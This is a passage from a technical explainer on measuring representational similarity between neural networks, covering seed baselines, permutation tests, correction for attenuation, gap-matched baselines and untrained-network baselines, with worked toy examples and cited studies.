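Sion required models to score at least 70% on short paths, which excluded three that scored between 55% and 61%. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, got all 40 screening questions right and then all 60 in a second test. For the main experiment, Sion kept only the 3,791 of 4,800 items on which the model chose correctly. Each item had only two options, so some of these correct choices may have been guesses. If the model either knew the answer or chose at random, about a quarter of its correct choices were lucky guesses.

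The probe still failed, identifying a state on the unchosen path in both members of a matched pair only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simpler method based on the text and the model's choice. Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. Screening had ruled out an incompetent model as the reason for the negative result, but the probe's unreliability contributed to it.

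### What a filtered score can support

Suppose the team uses separate runs to choose the items and finds a debiased CKA score of 0.8 on the shared successes, compared with 0.3 on random subsets of the same size. It can then claim that A and B have similar representations of the items they both solve, but not of the whole task, because the comparison excludes the 600 of 1,000 items that B fails. The comparison also doesn't show how B would represent those items if it could solve them.

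If the items that both models solve score only 0.3, B's failures on other items can't directly explain the low score, and it becomes more likely that the two models handle easy items differently. For example, B might recognise cows by the grass behind them, which works on typical photographs but fails on the rest. This shortcut would cause both the low score and the 55-point gap. The team could test for it by changing the backgrounds of the items that both models solve and checking whether B still gets them right.

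## What do baselines from repeated training runs show?

A CKA of 0.2 between models A and B is hard to interpret without a *seed baseline* for each architecture. To get one, the team trains the architecture several times, changing only the random seed, and compares the runs.

Suppose pairs of A runs average 0.8. If pairs of B runs also average 0.8, the score of 0.2 between A and B reflects some systematic difference between them. If pairs of B runs average only 0.2, variation within B explains at least part of the low score. A's baseline is the same in both cases, so the team also needs B's. B's baseline is also more likely to be low. In the earlier toy case, failing runs scored 0.50 with each other, while competent runs scored 0.83.

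The runs in a baseline must share the same data and task. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers and small language models on datasets that overlapped by controlled amounts. For some classifiers, they kept the images identical and changed only the labels, so that, for example, one network learned shapes and the other learned digits. In nearly all cases, similarity rose with data overlap and with task overlap. Two public releases of A trained on different data would therefore usually give too low a baseline.

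### Five runs of each architecture

Five runs of each architecture give 10 pairs within A, 10 within B and 25 across. The experiment has only ten independent units, the runs, because each run contributes to nine of the 45 scores. If one B run fails, it changes the scores of four of the ten B pairs and five of the 25 cross pairs.

A permutation test accounts for the fact that scores that share a run are not independent. The team averages the two baselines and subtracts the average cross score. It then reassigns the labels A and B among the ten runs, keeping five of each, and recalculates the difference from the same 45 scores. If architecture has no effect, the value from the real labels should be typical of the values from the reassigned ones. Ten runs split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Shuffling the 45 scores instead would treat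 them as independent and could make the result look far more certain than it is.

| Runs per architecture | Pairs within each | Cross pairs | Possible splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

With three runs each, the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however different the architectures are. Some recent studies use more runs. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares 30 language models per training condition, which gives 435 pairs. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses ten runs for each of three training objectives, and calculates confidence intervals by repeating the analysis ten times, leaving out a different run each time.

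Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind to tasks in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small transformers to calculate different properties of a reordered list of numbers. Pairs of models whose properties were mathematically related had a mean CKA of 0.1375, compared with 0.0903 for other pairs. Reassigning the task labels gave a p-value of 0.015 for this difference.

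A small p-value shows that the labels matter, but not why, because the test detects any systematic difference between A runs and B runs, including a performance gap. In the toy case, architecture has no effect of its own, but performance differs by 55 points. Every cross pair scores 0.29, below both baselines, so the test returns its smallest possible p-value.

Reusing the same five seeds for both architectures can slightly distort a baseline. The matched runs may see their training data in the same order, which could make them slightly more alike. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured a similar effect for seeds that choose the test sentences, with agreement between two language models 0.035 higher when they shared a seed. Giving all ten runs different seeds avoids the problem.

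The other mistake is to measure whether runs share the same pattern of similarity between layers, rather than whether their activations are similar. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 across three seeds, but these compare CKA values computed between layers within each run. Two runs could have nearly the same CKA values and still have very different activations.

### How much do runs of one architecture vary?

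The baseline similarity between repeated training runs depends on the task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two convolutional architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognise one of these features regardless of the other two, with five runs per condition. Using RSA, they found a mean similarity of 0.624 between networks trained on shape and 0.408 between networks trained on texture, the harder task. These averages pool results across layers and both architectures, but layer and architecture affected similarity much less than the task did.

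Hermann and Lampinen found the same pattern in small networks that read strings of ones and zeros. Runs were much more alike when the label depended on a feature that a single linear layer can extract than when it depended on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To explain this, they describe two ways to compute XOR with two hidden neurons.

| Inputs | Network 1: both on | Network 1: at least one on | Network 2: only the first on | Network 2: only the second on |
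|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 subtracts its first neuron from its second, and network 2 adds its two neurons. Both networks always give the correct answer, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.20, and RSA gives a negative correlation. Larger networks probably partly represent both solutions, which would explain why real training runs differ less than these two networks do.

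Language models also vary in how similar their representations are between training runs. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained GPT-2 small five times on each of five kinds of text. The table shows the average CKA between runs for 243 English sentences, in the last eight of the model's 12 layers. It also shows one run's accuracy on a test of English grammar, where guessing would score 0.50.

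| Training text | CKA between runs | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories in English | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Machine code, written as text | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Python | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Assembly code | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The machine-code models were almost as consistent as the story models, although they knew hardly any English grammar. Their activations had only two or three effective dimensions, so a few simple patterns could have produced the agreement. Runs can therefore have a high seed baseline without having learned the task. (The amount of training also varied, from about a third of a pass through the assembly code to nearly seven passes through the Python.)

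The choice of measure matters too, as Huang and colleagues found with recurrent networks. They trained 50 networks for each condition and stopped each one soon after it reached a set loss, so competence varied little between runs. For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts its next state from its recent ones. They then measured the distance between two networks' rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. To estimate the noise in this distance, they compared two halves of a single network's activity. Different networks were about ten times further apart than the two halves.

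By this measure, harder tasks made runs more alike, which seems to contradict Hermann and Lampinen. But when Huang and colleagues used SVCCA, which ignores how one state leads to the next, similarity did not follow the same trend. The team should therefore calculate its baselines with the same measure, inputs and layers as its cross score. Wider networks also had more consistent dynamics, so if A is wider than B, the two baselines may differ for that reason alone.

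A baseline also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the output probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. The runs started out alike, converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then, except in the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. The study measured outputs, but representations may go through similar phases, so a baseline from finished runs may not apply to an early checkpoint.

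Repeated runs can produce different solutions to a task, but they don't necessarily reveal all of them. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks that reached qualitatively different solutions despite identical settings. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), some features of the solution recurred across runs while others depended on the starting weights. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* points out that on many simple tasks, runs all settle on nearly the same minimal solution, even though others would work. A high baseline shows that one training procedure gives consistent results, but a different procedure might lead the same architecture to another solution.

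### Dividing by the baselines

Psychologists have long had to compare two tests that each measure something imperfectly. The tests' scores correlate less strongly than the abilities behind them, so psychologists divide the correlation by the geometric mean of the two tests' reliabilities. This is the *correction for attenuation*. For architectures, the seed baselines can serve as the reliabilities:

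$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\bar s_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar s_{AA}\,\bar s_{BB}}}$$

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* treats the same denominator as the upper limit on agreement between two language models. If one measurement has a reliability of 0.80 and the other 0.90, their agreement cannot exceed 0.85. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates each architecture's reliability from ten training seeds and combines it with the reliability of human ratings.

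*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) corrects a correlation between one trained model and brain recordings from 0.390 to 0.456. It adjusts only for noise in the recordings, because the model always gives the same activations for the same images. That is reasonable for a claim about one model, but a claim about an architecture also has to allow for variation between training runs.

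In the toy case, the normalised score is 0.29/√(0.83 × 0.50), or 0.45. To see what the division removes, suppose that all runs of an architecture share certain core patterns and that each run adds private ones. Let *C* be the sum of the squared strengths of the core patterns, and *T* the sum for all patterns. Two runs of A have only the core in common, so their CKA is *C*<sub>A</sub>/*T*<sub>A</sub>, and likewise for B. The cross score is Σ*ab*/√(*T*<sub>A</sub>*T*<sub>B</sub>), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of a core pattern in A and B. Dividing cancels both totals:

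$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{C_A\,C_B}}$$

This is the CKA between the two cores. In the toy case, A's core has an input pattern of strength 1 and a task pattern of strength 2, while B's has only the input pattern, so the result is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Normalising removes the effect of the private patterns but not that of B's missing task pattern, so it corrects for variability between runs but not for differences in competence.

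Normalising can change how large a difference looks. In Parra's study, CKA between the Python and C models was 0.50, below both seed baselines, and normalising raised it to 0.66. It raised CKA from 0.62 to 0.83 between models trained on C and on assembly versions of the same programs, but only from 0.23 to 0.29 between the Python and machine code models.

Dividing by a low baseline is risky because a small error in the baseline can greatly change the result. If architectures A and B score 0.20 with each other, and their baselines are 0.80 and 0.10, the normalised score is 0.71. If B's true baseline is 0.05, the normalised score becomes 1.00, and the architectures look identical rather than different. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* always gives the raw score beside the corrected one for this reason, and treats a value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

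Dividing by the baseline also doesn't remove chance similarity. If two unrelated architectures have a similarity of 0.40 by chance and both baselines are 0.70, the normalised score is 0.57 even though they share nothing. The team should use debiased CKA for the cross-model similarity and both baselines before dividing.

### A baseline with the same performance gap

Ordinary seed baselines compare runs that perform similarly, but the cross score compares a strong run with a weak one. This suggests adding a *gap-matched baseline*, which pairs a strong run of A with a weak run of A. The simplest example is the comparison suggested earlier between A's finished model and its own early checkpoint.

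In the toy case, a competent run of A and a failing run of A score 0.29 when compared with each other, the same as A and B. This comparison correctly shows that the performance gap is enough to explain the low score between A and B.

The weaker model in each pair could be a failed run or an early checkpoint. Some tasks produce both successful and failed runs, but on others the team might have to train many networks to find one failure, so checkpoints are easier to obtain. But an early checkpoint shares its starting weights with the finished version of the same run, which could make the two unusually similar. With five seeds, the team can avoid this by pairing each finished run with the early checkpoints of the other four, which gives 20 pairs.

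For a formal test, the weak checkpoints should come from five additional runs of A. The team would then have five weak A runs and five B runs, all at 40%, and would compare each with the same set of strong A runs. To test whether B is less similar to a strong A than a weak A is, the team would reassign the labels "weak A" and "B" among those ten runs. There are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.004.

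Parra's experiment comes close to this design. All the models have the same architecture, but only those trained on English stories did clearly better than chance on English grammar. CKA was 0.90 among the story-trained models and about 0.51 between them and the models trained on code. Differences in what networks have learned can therefore lower CKA by about 0.39 even when the architecture is the same. The training text also differed, so differences in competence may explain only part of the drop.

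A gap-matched baseline shares a limit with performance matching, because a weak A run and a B run can be equally accurate without having learned the same parts of the task. Also, if no B run reaches 95%, the team can build the baseline only from A, even though the same gap might change B's representation by a different amount.

The most important limit of this comparison is that it cannot show how B would represent the task if B solved it. Suppose A and B would solve the task in unrelated ways, but B has not yet solved it. In the earlier toy version of this case, A and B score 0.45. A strong and a weak run of A also score 0.45, because the weak run has only the input pattern. The cross score therefore equals the gap-matched baseline, even though the two architectures would reach different solutions. When the two scores are equal, the performance gap is enough to explain the low cross score.

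### Untrained models as a lower baseline

Shared inputs can make two networks' representations similar before the networks learn anything. Researchers measure this effect by comparing networks with random weights. The results differ widely between studies.

| Study | Measure | Untrained pairs | Trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | RSA | 0.619 | 0.408 (texture), 0.624 (shape) |
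| Parra | CKA | 0.67 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |

Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks were about as similar to one another as networks trained on shape, and more similar than networks trained on texture. Parra's untrained networks were slightly less alike than any trained group, but that figure comes from a single pair. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang found that 14 language models were much more similar before training than after it. They conclude that the transformer design makes models alike at the start and that training makes them less similar.

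Chance similarity could explain part of this result, because untrained activations tend to vary in more directions than trained ones. If we shuffle the rows of one matrix, the average linear CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where *D* is the effective number of dimensions measured on the *n* inputs. Parra's untrained networks had between 62 and 83 effective dimensions on 243 sentences, so their chance floor was about 0.3, well below 0.67.

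Usama and Chang used 800 problems. Their untrained models would need about 690 effective dimensions, out of a possible 799, to reach 0.864 by chance alone, which is unlikely. But with fewer dimensions, chance could still account for part of the score. Suppose the trained models had 50 effective dimensions and the untrained ones had 400. Calibrating for chance as Gröger and colleagues do would give about 0.59 for trained pairs and 0.73 for untrained pairs, shrinking the difference from 0.25 to 0.14. If the untrained models had 550 effective dimensions instead, their pairs would drop to 0.56, below the trained pairs.

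Usama and Chang don't report a shuffled control, which would settle the matter with little extra work. For example, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shuffles one model's sentences once for each pair of languages and recalculates CKA at every layer.

Nearest-neighbour overlap gives better evidence that the difference is real. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained pairs and 0.435 for trained pairs, while chance would give about 0.006 with five neighbours and 800 problems. Untrained models were therefore more alike in which problems they placed close together, even if chance inflated the CKA difference.

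That agreement may come from the problems as much as from the transformer design. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats and lengths, and even random weights can respond to length or repeated words. If the untrained models mainly separated the problems by benchmark, they would share many neighbours. Repeating the comparison within a single benchmark would test this.

The result may also depend on the layer. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, higher than the 0.864 for untrained pairs. The team should therefore compare trained and untrained versions of A and B at the same layers. It should also compare B with its untrained version. If those two are nearly identical, B's low similarity to A may reflect how little B learned.

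However, a classifier can sometimes solve a task using an untrained network's activations. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's activations to decide which of two images contained more dots. The classifiers were 84.5% accurate with an untrained network and 85.4% with one trained on photographs. The gap was larger on a harder task, in which one image had a larger proportion of white dots but the other had more white dots in total. Accuracy on this task was 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one. Before using an untrained network as a baseline with no competence, the team should check how well a classifier can perform the team's own task from that network's activations.
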